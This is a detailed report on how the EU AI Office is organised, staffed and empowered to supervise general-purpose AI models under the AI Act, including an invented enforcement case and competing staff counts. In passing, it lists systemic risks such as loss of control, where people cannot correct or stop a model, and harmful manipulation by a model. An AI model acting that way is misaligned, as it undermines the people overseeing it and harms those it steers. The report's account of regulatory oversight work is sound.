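# How the EU AI Office is organised, staffed and equipped to oversee frontier AI models

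## What the AI Office is and how it is divided into units

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that supervises the companies behind general-purpose AI models such as those in ChatGPT and Claude. Lucilla Sioli heads the office, which is a directorate in the Commission's digital department, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT). The Commission set it up in January 2024 to help carry out the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. Providers' duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrective measures or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

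Besides supervision, Sioli coordinates the EU's AI strategy and its AI research and innovation work, according to *Lucilla Sioli*, a biography from IHI, an EU health research partnership on whose board she sits. Four of the Office's six units fund or promote AI.

### Four terms from the AI Act

A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many different products. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. The provider is the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market.

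Providers of the most capable models have extra duties, including model evaluation and risk assessment, because lawmakers believed those models posed a systemic risk, meaning a danger to society at large and not just to individual users. The Commission's examples of such risks, which AP quoted in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. A model enters the systemic-risk category if it reaches a defined level of capability or if the Commission designates it. Training compute is a proxy for capability. Under Article 51 of the Act, the Commission presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, or single arithmetic steps), though the provider can contest this.

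The Code of Practice is a voluntary document that sets out detailed ways to meet the duties on general-purpose models. The AI Office helped to draw it up, and providers may demonstrate compliance by following it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office Summary*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not. Whether companies sign affects the Office's workload, because the Commission has told those outside the Code to expect more requests for information, as Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

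### A directorate and not an agency

The Commission created the Office through its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024). Negotiators had reached a political agreement on the AI Act the month before, but the EU had not yet adopted it, and the Commission wanted preparations to start at once. Kroet's *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge* described the Office as a restructuring of an existing Commission unit on AI. Sioli, who was to lead it, had been an EU official since 1997 and was already the Commission's director for AI and digital industry. The new units took effect on 16 June 2024.

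The AI Office is part of DG CONNECT's administrative structure and works under that department's annual management plan. Unlike an EU agency such as ENISA, the cybersecurity agency, it has no legal personality or budget of its own. In a footnote to the founding decision, the Commission ruled out even the looser status of a "European Office" under the EU's financial rules. The AI Act likewise defines the AI Office as a "Commission's function" and provides that any reference to the Office means the Commission.

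Descriptions of the AI Office often attribute the Commission's powers to it. The OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies, says that the Office itself imposes fines. Christoph also writes that the Office gains powers, but adds that the Commission imposes the fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, says more precisely that the powers belong to the Commission, "acting through" its AI Office.

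People at the Office are Commission employees under Commission staff rules. The European Commission's *Call CNECT RL AI/2026/FG III-IV* (2026), a vacancy notice for more specialists at the Office, lists the Commission as the employer and DG CONNECT as the department, and the posts are for contract staff on the Commission's ordinary grades. Sioli therefore cannot set her own pay scale for people who might otherwise work at an AI company.

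Under Article 8 of the founding decision, the European Commission drew the Office's permanent officials from DG CONNECT staff who already managed AI work or who moved over from other teams there, "in the light of budgetary constraints". It pays for external staff by redirecting administrative funds from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU spending programme for digital technology, and covers the Office's operating costs from that programme's artificial intelligence heading. By default, then, an extra official for model supervision has to come from another DG CONNECT team. The decision also allows new posts through the Commission's annual allocation of staff, but the Office has to compete for those like any other directorate.

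Final decisions are also made above the Office. Its staff investigate possible infringements by, in the words of the founding decision, "assisting in the preparation of decisions of the Commission". A vacancy notice for lawyers from the European Commission (2024) likewise says that the Office works on the basis of powers that the Act gives to the Commission. Sioli's superiors are Roberto Viola, the Director-General of DG CONNECT, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, according to Wikipedia's *Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology*. A fine on a large American developer would therefore be an act of the EU's political executive. AP noted in July 2026 that recent EU antitrust fines on American technology companies had irked US President Donald Trump, and commissioners would probably consider that sort of reaction at least sometimes when deciding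 on cases from the Office.

Christoph points out that having a single enforcer also has an advantage: it avoids the fragmentation that has slowed enforcement of the EU's data protection law, which 27 national authorities apply with unequal resources. The Office also sits in the same department as the teams that enforce the EU's laws on online platforms and digital markets, and its founding decision requires it to coordinate with their work when an AI product falls under several laws. It can turn to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, another Commission service, for testing models.

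### The supervisory work since 2 August 2026

Most of the AI Office's new work comes from a few articles in the AI Act. Christoph describes the powers in Articles 91 to 93 as increasingly severe steps, backed by fines under Article 101.

| Work | Article | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Reading documentation | 53 and 55 | Staff check technical documentation, summaries of training data and safety reports against the provider's duties. Article 55 covers models with systemic risk. |
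| Requesting information | 91 | Staff demand documents or answers from a provider. |
| Evaluating models | 92 | Staff, or independent experts whom the Commission appoints, test the model itself when the documents are not enough or when the scientific panel, a body of outside experts, raises an alert. They can ask for access through a programming interface and for source code. |
| Ordering measures | 93 | The Commission requires the provider to comply or to reduce a risk and, in the extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. |
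| Preparing fines | 101 | Staff build the case for a Commission fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. |

Before requesting access to a model or corrective measures, staff may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

The Office's workload is also set to grow under the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025 and negotiators agreed on in May 2026. As proposed, it would put the Office in charge of AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and of AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. The Office would then supervise both a chatbot and its underlying model whenever one company makes both.

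### Six units and two advisers

On its web page about the Office, the European Commission's *European AI Office*, the Commission listed six units and two advisers in May 2026:

- Excellence in AI and Robotics (unit A.1) supports and funds research and development, as the Commission put it in the launch announcement that ran in EUbusiness' *EU's new AI Office to act as global standard-setter in Artificial Intelligence*. The head of unit is Cécile Huet, according to EUmatrix, a directory of EU officials.
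- Regulation and Compliance (A.2) handles the legal application and enforcement of the AI Act. It prepares guidance and secondary legislation and supports the work on codes of practice and technical standards, according to CPDP's *Kilian Gross*, a conference biography of its former head.
- AI Safety (A.3) evaluates models with systemic risk, and works with industry and others to identify such risks and ways of reducing them. This description, like the next two, comes from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Why work at the EU AI Office?*, a guide for job applicants.
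- AI Innovation and Policy Coordination monitors trends and investment in order to foster innovation.
- AI for Societal Good works on beneficial uses such as weather modelling, cancer diagnosis and "digital twins" (detailed computer replicas) for reconstruction.
- AI in Health and Life Sciences deals with EU policy and shared infrastructure for genomic data, medical images and AI tools in medicine. Saila Rinne heads it, according to Luxinnovation's *Saila Rinne*, a speaker's profile.
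- The lead scientific adviser guides the Office's scientific approach to general-purpose models, with a focus on testing and evaluation. Euronews (2025) quoted the Commission's job advertisement, in which the adviser works closely with the safety unit.
- The adviser for international affairs, Juha Heikkilä at the time of the applicants' guide, represents the Office in talks abroad.

Supervision of models falls to Regulation and Compliance and to AI Safety, with the lead scientific adviser in support. Of these, only AI Safety has frontier models as its whole remit. Regulation and Compliance looks after the rest of the AI Act as well, including its uniform application across 27 countries, and that has been slow going: Marcelin found in March 2026 that the Commission's list of national contact points for the Act covered only eight of them. (How the two units divide a case between them is a matter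 for the next section.)

The other four units work on promoting AI. The Commission invests more than €1 billion a year in AI research and innovation, according to *The European AI Office*, a mid-2025 article on data.europa.eu. The Office also coordinates the AI Continent Action Plan, under which the EU is setting up 13 "AI Factories" and up to five much larger "gigafactories" to give European developers computing power. Sioli is therefore responsible both for helping a European AI industry grow and for policing companies in it, including Mistral.

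The units differ in size, so counting them gives only a rough idea of where the Office puts its effort. In June 2026 Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had over 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit, as reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

The Commission can change this structure without amending the AI Act. The Office had five units in June 2024 and six a year later, with the addition of the health unit. On 1 July 2025 the Commission reorganised DG CONNECT as a whole, partly to strengthen its AI teams (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission remaps digital department to bolster platform, cyber, AI teams*).

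The six units appear not to have changed since May 2026. The European Commission's page for the department, *Communications Networks, Content and Technology*, has an organisation chart dated 1 July 2026. A month later, tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian news report that drew on Politico, still described AI Safety as "one of six" units. AP reported on 31 July that the EU had rolled out a "new team" and was adding 38 people to the Office, but this probably refers to staff and powers rather than a new unit, since the safety unit had already spent two years preparing for enforcement.

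The Office's leadership has changed more than its structure. Kilian Gross, who ran Regulation and Compliance and was Sioli's deputy, was promoted in November 2025 to lead another DG CONNECT directorate, according to MLex's *Kilian Gross named director for emerging digital technologies at EU Commission* (2025). A month later, Matthieu Delescluse became the first permanent head of the safety unit, a post that had been vacant since June 2024. The Office still had no lead scientific adviser then, as Bertuzzi (2025) noted in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who works on the mathematical verification of autonomous and AI systems, got that post in summer 2026. He arrived as the EU was beginning to enforce key parts of the Act, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor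 at The AI Office*.

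## The AI Safety unit, the compliance unit and the lead scientific adviser

One of the fullest public descriptions of the AI Safety unit is in a job advertisement for an administrative assistant (European Commission, 2025). According to the advertisement, the unit's staff develop testing protocols, assess the capabilities and risks of models, and deal directly with the leading AI developers on compliance. They check whether companies follow the Code of Practice, lead the design of model cards (short standard descriptions of a model and its limits) and represent the EU in international work on AI safety. They also respond when the scientific panel raises an alert about a frontier model.

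The unit also does legal work that, judging by the two units' names, one might expect Regulation and Compliance to do. According to the same notice, it "prepares Commission decisions to request documentation and information" and works on other enforcement measures, including investigations of possible violations.

### The safety unit's risks and people

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for contract staff to work mainly in the two supervisory units, seeks specialists in the four risks that the Commission usually gives as examples of systemic risk: models helping someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyber offence, where models find and exploit weaknesses in software; loss of control, where people can no longer reliably correct or stop a model; and harmful manipulation, where a model steers what people believe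 or do against their interests. The call also allows for specialists in other risks to public health, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

The Commission does not appear to have published how the safety unit divides into teams. The call lists ten kinds of technology specialist. Some would attack models to find their weaknesses (red-teaming) or study how to prevent theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Others would run surveys and experiments on AI's effects on society, track the supply of AI chips, or forecast what models will be able to do. But the Commission wants these specialists for both units, so the list is only a rough guide to the safety unit's mix of skills.

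A few of the unit's technical staff are known by name. Transformer's autumn 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives the backgrounds of three. Jan Brauner, the unit's first member of staff, was a researcher at the University of Oxford and at RAND, an American research organisation. Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. At least two of the AI Office's staff left for UK AISI in 2025, according to public LinkedIn posts found by Transformer, which did not name them. It is unclear whether Brauner, Möller and Grosse-Holz are all still at the unit. In June 2026 most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, according to the answer from Virkkunen that Agence Europe reported.

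### Which unit does what

Regulation and Compliance has a much wider job. The European Commission (2025) listed the unit's tasks in a December 2025 vacancy notice for a team leader for the whole Office's communications. The unit works on guidance, secondary legislation and standards, runs the secretariat of the AI Board, where the member states meet, and reviews the Act's list of high-risk uses. It also deals with the rules on banned practices and helps Sioli administer the Office's staff and money. On enforcement, it "contributes to investigations and possible infringements" and "administers sanctions".

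Together, the two notices suggest that the safety unit prepares information requests and looks into possible violations, while the compliance unit helps with the investigation and is in charge of penalties. The European Commission's *Team Leader Technical Requirements, Conformity Assessment and Regulated Products* (2025), an earlier notice from the compliance unit, says the two units jointly enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Soulier Avocats' *European Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership*, a law firm's account from the time of the launch, says the compliance unit itself handles investigations. The Commission may have moved work to the safety unit after that, but it seems more likely that the law firm paraphrased loosely.

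How the two units split the work probably also depends on the subject. The compliance unit works with another DG CONNECT directorate to develop the Office's approach to copyright. A complaint that a provider had ignored copyright in its training data would therefore probably start with the compliance unit, and might hardly involve the safety unit.

For an investigation, the Commission puts people with different skills into one case team. It was already planning this in early 2024, before the units existed, when it advertised for its first technology specialists (the Future of Life Institute's *The AI Office is hiring* describes the posts). The 2026 call is for four kinds of recruit: technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists who keep track of each provider, and paralegals who manage files and deadlines. The Commission will place recruits according to their strengths and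 the Office's needs, so lawyers could end up in either unit. The safety and compliance units therefore don't divide neatly into scientists and lawyers.

### An invented case

Suppose a developer releases a model with systemic risk and sends the Office a flawed safety report. The example is fictional, but the legal steps are real. Most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how the Commission evaluates models and conducts proceedings that can end in a fine. The Commission adopted it on 20 July 2026. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), eight days after the enforcement powers began. The regulation does not mention the Office's units, so this account relies on vacancy notices or inference to establish who does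 what at each step.

1. An operations specialist logs the report and passes it to the people who follow that developer. The 2026 call documents this job, which includes sorting incoming communications and flagging missed deadlines. That the report goes to the safety unit first is an inference from the unit's task of monitoring the Code.

2. Technical staff find a gap. Say the developer tested for loss of control on a version of the model without internet access, but sells the model with it. The call documents that technology specialists detect and analyse possible infringements. The lead scientific adviser may see the report at this stage, since his job includes advice on particular frontier models, but this is a guess.

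3. The case team asks for the missing tests. It can first invite the developer to a structured dialogue. If that does not settle the matter, the safety unit prepares a Commission decision requesting the documents, a task that its own notice documents. Lawyers from the compliance unit presumably check the draft, though no notice spells that out.

4. The documents arrive but leave the question open, and the team considers testing the model itself. To get access, the Commission has to adopt a decision that specifies the technical means, the conditions and the deadline. It can ask for far more than an ordinary customer gets: source code, the model's weights, the servers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. Its access can match that of the developer's own employees. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would show what the testers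 are doing. The regulation documents all of this. The safety unit would probably run the tests, because assessing models is its stated task, but the Commission may appoint outside experts to do so.

5. If the tests turn up something urgent, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, and can even keep the model off the market. For this it needs a risk of serious damage, for instance to health, and evidence that at first sight shows an infringement. These conditions are in the regulation. Which unit would draft the order is unknown.

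6. Otherwise the Commission opens proceedings and sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes of evidence. It can see the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets blacked out. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see unredacted documents from the file, and the Commission's internal papers stay closed even to them. The regulation documents these steps. The compliance unit would presumably manage them, because it administers sanctions.

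7. The Commission either fines the developer or closes the case by a formal decision. It can reopen a closed case if the developer breaks binding commitments or supplied misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. The regulation documents these outcomes too, but not whether all the commissioners vote or one of them signs on the others' behalf.

The sixth step could take up a lot of staff time. Before the Commission discloses confidential material, it has to consider each document separately and weigh the provider's right to defend itself against the harm to whoever supplied the document. A case against one provider may well include papers from its competitors or customers. If this work falls to the compliance unit, it will compete for staff time with guidance, standards and the unit's other work under the AI Act.

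The regulation gives the Commission five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct is continuing, from the day it ends, but sets no deadline for finishing a case. Each investigative step, such as a request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five years, up to a maximum of ten in total, not counting time in court. A short-staffed office can therefore work slowly without losing its right to fine. But companies replace their frontier models within months, and a fine several years later would do little to reduce the risk from the model it concerned.

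### The lead scientific adviser's job

The adviser belongs to neither unit. The European Commission's *Objava slobodnog radnog mjesta glavnog znanstvenog savjetnika* (2024), the Croatian version of the vacancy notice, lists the adviser's duties and states that the adviser reports to the Office's director. The adviser develops methods for assessing risk and measures and benchmarks of model capabilities, and works on evaluation protocols and procedures for validating them. The adviser also develops good practice for reducing risks, including cybersecurity standards, and advises on the assessment of individual frontier models. Because the adviser contributes to policies that promote AI innovation in Europe as well, the job, like Sioli's, covers both of the Office's missions.

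The notice mentions no staff for the adviser to manage and no power to make decisions. The people who carry out evaluations work for the head of the safety unit, not the adviser. The influence of the adviser's scientific judgement will therefore depend a good deal on relations with the head of unit and with Sioli.

The lead scientific adviser has a high rank. The European Commission's *Lead Scientific Adviser for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the official vacancy page, gives the grade as AD 13, on a scale for administrators that runs from AD 5 to AD 16. The notice offered a temporary contract of four years, with an extension of at most two. Candidates needed a doctorate or equivalent, at least ten years' experience in AI or a related field and 15 years of professional experience overall. They also had to hold a security clearance or be able to get one. Until clearance is granted, the adviser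 may not see documents that the EU classifies as confidential or above, or attend meetings about them, which could affect work on weapons risks.

These are the terms the Commission advertised, and nobody has publicly confirmed that Alessandro Abate got the same ones. If he did, his contract would run until 2030, or 2032 with the full extension. The University of Oxford still described him as Professor of Verification and Control in its computer science department when it announced his appointment, so he may be keeping some connection with the university.

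Abate researches the verification and control of stochastic systems. This work uses mathematics to calculate how likely a system subject to chance is to stay within set limits, and to steer the system so that it does. That is a respectable background for deciding what counts as adequate evidence of safety, but it is further from the daily work of evaluating large language models, which is mostly experimental. The notice listed experience in AI evaluations, AI safety or building large frontier systems as an advantage, but not a requirement.

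It is also a little unclear whether Abate still belongs to the scientific panel that advises the Office. The European Commission's web page *AI scientific panel*, last updated on 5 November 2026, still lists him among the panel's 60 independent experts, though that listing may be out of date. If the listing is correct, he works for the Office and also sits on the independent body that advises it.

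### Two years of vacancies

On 13 June 2024, Table.Media (2024) relayed a report by the French news service Contexte that Dragoș Tudorache would head the safety unit. Tudorache was one of the two members who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, and he had argued strongly for an AI agency or office at EU level. But on 17 June, the day after the new units took effect, Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) listed the post as vacant, along with that of scientific adviser. The other four units all had heads. It is unclear why Tudorache did not get the job, or whether the Commission had ever decided to appoint him.

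MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser* reported that the Commission first looked for the scientific adviser among people already working for the EU. It found no one suitable. Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser*, reported that the Commission decided in October 2024 to let outsiders apply, and that "internal political dynamics" had initially delayed the search. The advertisement ran from 15 November to 13 December 2024.

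*EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the Commission was still choosing a lead scientific adviser in May 2025, although a senior official at the Office said dozens of people had applied. It also reported that the Commission would prefer a European, though the Commission's notice had already made EU citizenship a condition. The Commission had reason to be careful about nationality. In 2023 it had chosen an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief competition economist, and she withdrew after a political backlash that included criticism from the French president, Emmanuel Macron.

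Bertuzzi reported on 19 December 2025 that Matthieu Delescluse had been appointed to lead the safety unit, which had gone 18 months without a permanent head. Delescluse had two decades of experience in digital policy, which suggests an administrator more than a scientist. Abate was appointed lead scientific adviser about a year and a half after applications for the post had closed.

### Whether the vacancies did damage

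In autumn 2024, a little over 100 days after the Office's launch, two researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, warned about the empty posts. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel focused mainly on the lead scientific adviser. They argued that the adviser would strongly influence whom the Office hired and how it worked, and that without a well-qualified leader it would struggle to attract good scientists. They considered talent the main bottleneck because the Office has to answer unsolved questions, such as how to tell whether a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk.

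Petropoulos and Reddel compared the Office with its British and American counterparts. Less than three months after it was founded, the British institute had hired people with over 50 years of combined experience at frontier AI companies. In a similar time, the American institute had made Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, its head of AI safety. Petropoulos and Reddel urged the Commission to invite leading scientists to apply for the post of lead scientific adviser, and thought it very unlikely that the EU institutions already employed a suitable candidate.

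They were right on that last point, as the Commission's failed internal search showed. Their comparison is weaker, because the British and American institutes were research bodies, not regulators, while the Commission had to fill a post inside a civil service. But that difference only partly excuses the Commission, since it would have to compete for many of the same people anyway.

Petropoulos and Reddel's prediction about recruitment is harder to judge. Even without a permanent head or a scientific adviser to work with, the safety unit attracted capable people, including Grosse-Holz, who came from the institute they had held up as a model. Transformer nonetheless found in autumn 2025 that the Office was struggling to hire. The people it interviewed blamed pay, slow procedures and the small pool of European experts. Those obstacles would have existed even with both posts filled, so I would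 not attribute much of the difficulty to the vacancies.

The Code of Practice is evidence on the other side, because the Office finished it while both posts were empty. The Office missed the deadline of 2 May 2025, but an official told Kroet that the delay came from requests to extend the consultations, which is unrelated to who headed the safety unit. The Code was ready by the time providers' duties began that August, and 27 companies had signed it by mid-September, according to Transformer.

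The Code shows that the Office as a whole could deliver a large document on general-purpose models without the two appointments, but it is weak evidence that the safety unit did not need a head. Thirteen outside experts led the work, about 1,000 participants commented, and the compliance unit, which had a permanent head, facilitated the process. The safety unit's clearest documented role came afterwards, in monitoring whether signatories comply.

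The timing of the law also limited the harm from the vacancies. The Commission could not compel a provider to do anything until 2 August 2026, so it cannot have lost any enforcement cases because of them. Delescluse had been in the job for more than seven months when the powers began, but Abate had been in his for a few weeks at most. He was supposed to lead the work on risk assessment and evaluation methods, and the safety unit had to prepare those methods for its first investigations largely without him. This was probably the greatest harm the long search for an adviser did to the Office.

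## How many people work on frontier models, and who pays for them

About 40 of the AI Office's roughly 145 staff worked in the AI Safety unit in the summer of 2026, when enforcement began. Published counts from that summer range from 35 to 145, mostly because some officials and journalists counted the whole Office, others the two supervisory units together, and others only the people who work on the most capable models.

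### Counting the Office and its units

The best-known count of the Office's staff, more than 125, is out of date. The European Commission gives this figure on its page about the Office, and Transformer reported the same number in autumn 2025. The Commission has since updated the page to add the political agreement of 7 May 2026 on the Digital Omnibus, but it did not change the staff count. Euronews still gave 125 for the Office on 9 November 2026 in *¿Quién vigila la IA en EE.UU.?*, an article about the American AI safety centre.

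Virkkunen gave more recent figures in June 2026: over 140 staff, with over 40 in the safety unit. According to Agence Europe, she was replying to Piotr Müller, a Polish MEP, who had asked after revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. She singled out cybersecurity among the technical backgrounds of the safety unit's staff.

More staff counts appeared around 2 August, when the enforcement powers began. A Commission official gave a total of about 145, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish news report. The same report cites an outside researcher's estimate that about 35 people work on the most powerful models. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports 36 people in the unit that evaluates cutting-edge models. Politico counted 37 civil servants in unit A.3, according to Οικονομικός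 Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, and tportal. In late September, the New York Times put the safety unit at about 40 people, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026).

*EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, a Cyprus News Agency report carried by Politis, gives a broader count of 71 people in the Regulation and Compliance and AI Safety units combined.

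The oldest figures in circulation date from December 2024 and are attributed to Axel Voss, a German MEP. They put the Office's staff at about 85, with 30 working on the AI Act. These are the least reliable figures in the table because the original statement is hard to trace. Where a source gives no total for the Office, the share is calculated from an assumed total of 145 staff.

| Date | Source | Who is in the count | Number | Share of the Office |
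|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Attributed to Voss | Whole Office | About 85 | |
| December 2024 | Attributed to Voss | Staff working on the AI Act | 30 | 35% |
| Autumn 2025, still online in 2026 | European Commission | Whole Office | More than 125 | |
| June 2026 | Virkkunen, via Agence Europe | Whole Office | More than 140 | |
| June 2026 | Virkkunen, via Agence Europe | AI Safety unit | Over 40 | About 29% |
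| Late July 2026 | The Next Web | Unit evaluating cutting-edge models | 36 | 25% |
| Late July 2026 | Politis | Both supervisory units | 71 | 49% |
| Around 2 August 2026 | Politico, via tportal | AI Safety unit | 37 | 26% |
| Early August 2026 | Commission official, via Dagens PS | Whole Office | About 145 | |
| Early August 2026 | Outside researcher, via Dagens PS | Staff on the most capable models | About 35 | 24% |
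| September 2026 | New York Times, via Uuk | AI Safety unit | About 40 | 28% |

The Next Web gave no source for its figure of 36. The figure appeared within days of Politico's 37 and differs by one person, so the two most likely come from slightly different lists of the same unit's staff.

The gap between "over 40" in June and 37 at the start of August is harder to explain. Some people may have left in between. The unit does lose staff. One former member named by tportal, Wout Schellaert, had tested models for OpenAI as an outside contractor in 2023, joined the Commission in early 2025 and has since left. Politico may also have counted only the Commission's own employees, while Virkkunen had good reason to include experts on loan from national governments because she was answering a question about capacity. The Commission doesn't publish the names of junior staff, so outsiders can't check.

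Virkkunen's figure is the best supported, because she is the commissioner responsible and gave it formally to the Parliament, and the New York Times reported nearly the same number three months later. Politico's 37 is a reasonable lower figure. Whichever figure one uses, the safety unit makes up between 25% and 30% of the Office.

Subtracting the safety unit's staff from the 71 leaves some 30 to 34 people in Regulation and Compliance, which also handles the rest of the AI Act. Some of its lawyers work on general-purpose models, but the Commission has not published how many. The number of people who supervise frontier models is therefore between about 37 and 71, and probably much closer to 37.

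Even fewer people could test a model themselves. The safety unit's 40 or so staff include its head and administrative assistants, and Virkkunen's "majority" with technical backgrounds could be as few as 21 people.

### Why 53, 38 and 40 new posts are mostly the same posts

There have been three announcements of new staff since November 2025. MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported that the Office planned to hire 53 more people. In July 2026, AP wrote that the EU was expanding the Office by 38 people. The same month, the European Commission's call for contract agents estimated about 40 jobs during 2027. If these are all separate jobs, they add up to about 131 new people, which would nearly double the Office.

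In the financial statement accompanying its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the European Commission estimated that the Office's new tasks under the Omnibus would take 53 full-time posts. It asked for 38 new posts and planned to cover the other 15 by moving existing staff, so the Office would gain fewer than 53 people.

By type of contract, the 53 are 43 contract agents, five seconded national experts (civil servants on loan from member states) and five permanent officials. The 15 people whom the Office would move are:

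- five officials;
- about five contract agents with legal and procedural expertise, who would take on enforcement;
- three contract agents for a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies can test AI systems, from 2028;
- two people with IT and administrative backgrounds, to run tools such as case handling and a registry of AI systems.

So all five officials would come from existing staff, and the Office would gain no permanent posts. If the other ten people it moves are all contract agents, the 38 new posts would go to 33 contract agents and five seconded experts.

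AP's figure of 38 matches the financial statement exactly, so it almost certainly refers to the same posts. The Commission was still collecting applications for 2027 until 8 September, so the new people were unlikely to be about to start, although AP's wording suggests they were. It is also possible that AP mistook the existing 37-person safety unit for a new team, but the exact match makes that less likely.

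The roughly 40 contract jobs in the July call are probably the same posts again. The Commission does not say so, and the financial statement implies closer to 33 new contract agents. The Commission may have replaced the seconded experts with contract agents, or added a few jobs to make up for people who leave. Either way, the Office can expect about 40 more people in total from the three announcements.

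### Posts announced and people at work

Even those 40 jobs are only planned. The Commission based its 2026 costs on six months' employment, which implies that it hoped staff would start by mid-2026, but the July call put the jobs in 2027.

The Office's previous hiring plan also took longer than expected. In autumn 2025, according to Transformer, the Office had more than 125 staff and intended to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. It had "more than 140" in June 2026 and about 145 in August, eight months after the deadline. That is a net increase of about 20, though the Office may have hired more people than that, since some recruits would have replaced leavers.

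If the Commission fills all 40 posts and nobody leaves, the two supervisory units will grow by 56 percent, from 71 people to 111, and will make up 60 percent of an Office of about 185. They would still have far fewer than the 200 people Voss wanted for them.

The Commission wants four kinds of recruit but gives no number for each, so it is not yet clear how many of the 40 would go to the AI Safety unit. An even split would bring the unit to around 60 people.

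### What the Digital Omnibus adds to the work

The new posts come with wider supervisory duties. The AI Act distinguishes between a model, such as GPT-5, and an AI system, which is the product that people use. The Office was set up to supervise models, but under the Digital Omnibus it also supervises systems whose maker built the underlying model, and systems inside very large online platforms or search engines. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the first category includes systems whose model was made by another company in the same corporate group. National authorities remain responsible for most other systems.

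ChatGPT falls into both categories. OpenAI makes both the product and the model, and the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the EU's law on online platforms, as Uuk reports. A case about ChatGPT could therefore involve duties on the model, on the system and under the platform law, which another part of DG CONNECT enforces.

Supervising a system involves different work from supervising a model. In the financial statement, the European Commission expected staff to examine documentation, training and testing data, and sometimes the source code of high-risk systems (those used in sensitive areas such as recruitment or policing). They would also oversee trials in real-world conditions, deal with serious incidents and complaints, and check systems that a provider had classified as not high-risk. The Office would also have to assess some systems before they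 could go on sale. This last task is especially demanding because a regulator can choose which investigations to open but can't reasonably ignore a company that needs its approval to launch a product.

The sandbox may be less of a burden than the Commission planned for. Under the proposal, the Office was to set one up at EU level from 2028. But according to a European Parliament summary, the Office "may" do so, which would let it postpone or drop the project if it were short of staff.

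Politis reports that the Omnibus also postponed the rules for standalone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products until 2 August 2028. If recruitment goes to plan, this gives the Office time to have most of the new staff in place before the hardest new work begins. Some of the new work has already started. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are talking to a machine, and deepfakes have had to carry clear labels. Bans on systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material follow on 2 December 2026. Staff will also have to read what arrives through the separate channels the Office has opened for complaints from the public, reports from whistleblowers, and concerns from companies that build on other developers' models.

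### How much of the growth is left for frontier models

On paper, all 53 posts the Commission requested were for the new tasks, and none were for the work the Office was already doing on models. The Commission told lawmakers that current staff levels were "only sufficient for the current scope of supervision".

The Commission plans to give the Office 38 new people and put 53 on the new tasks, so the other 15 would come from existing staff. If all 15 came from the two supervisory units, those units would have 56 people left for their existing work, down from 71 in July 2026. If all 15 came from the four units that promote AI, the number would stay at 71. The Commission has not said which units would give up staff, although people with legal and procedural expertise are most likely to come from Regulation and Compliance.

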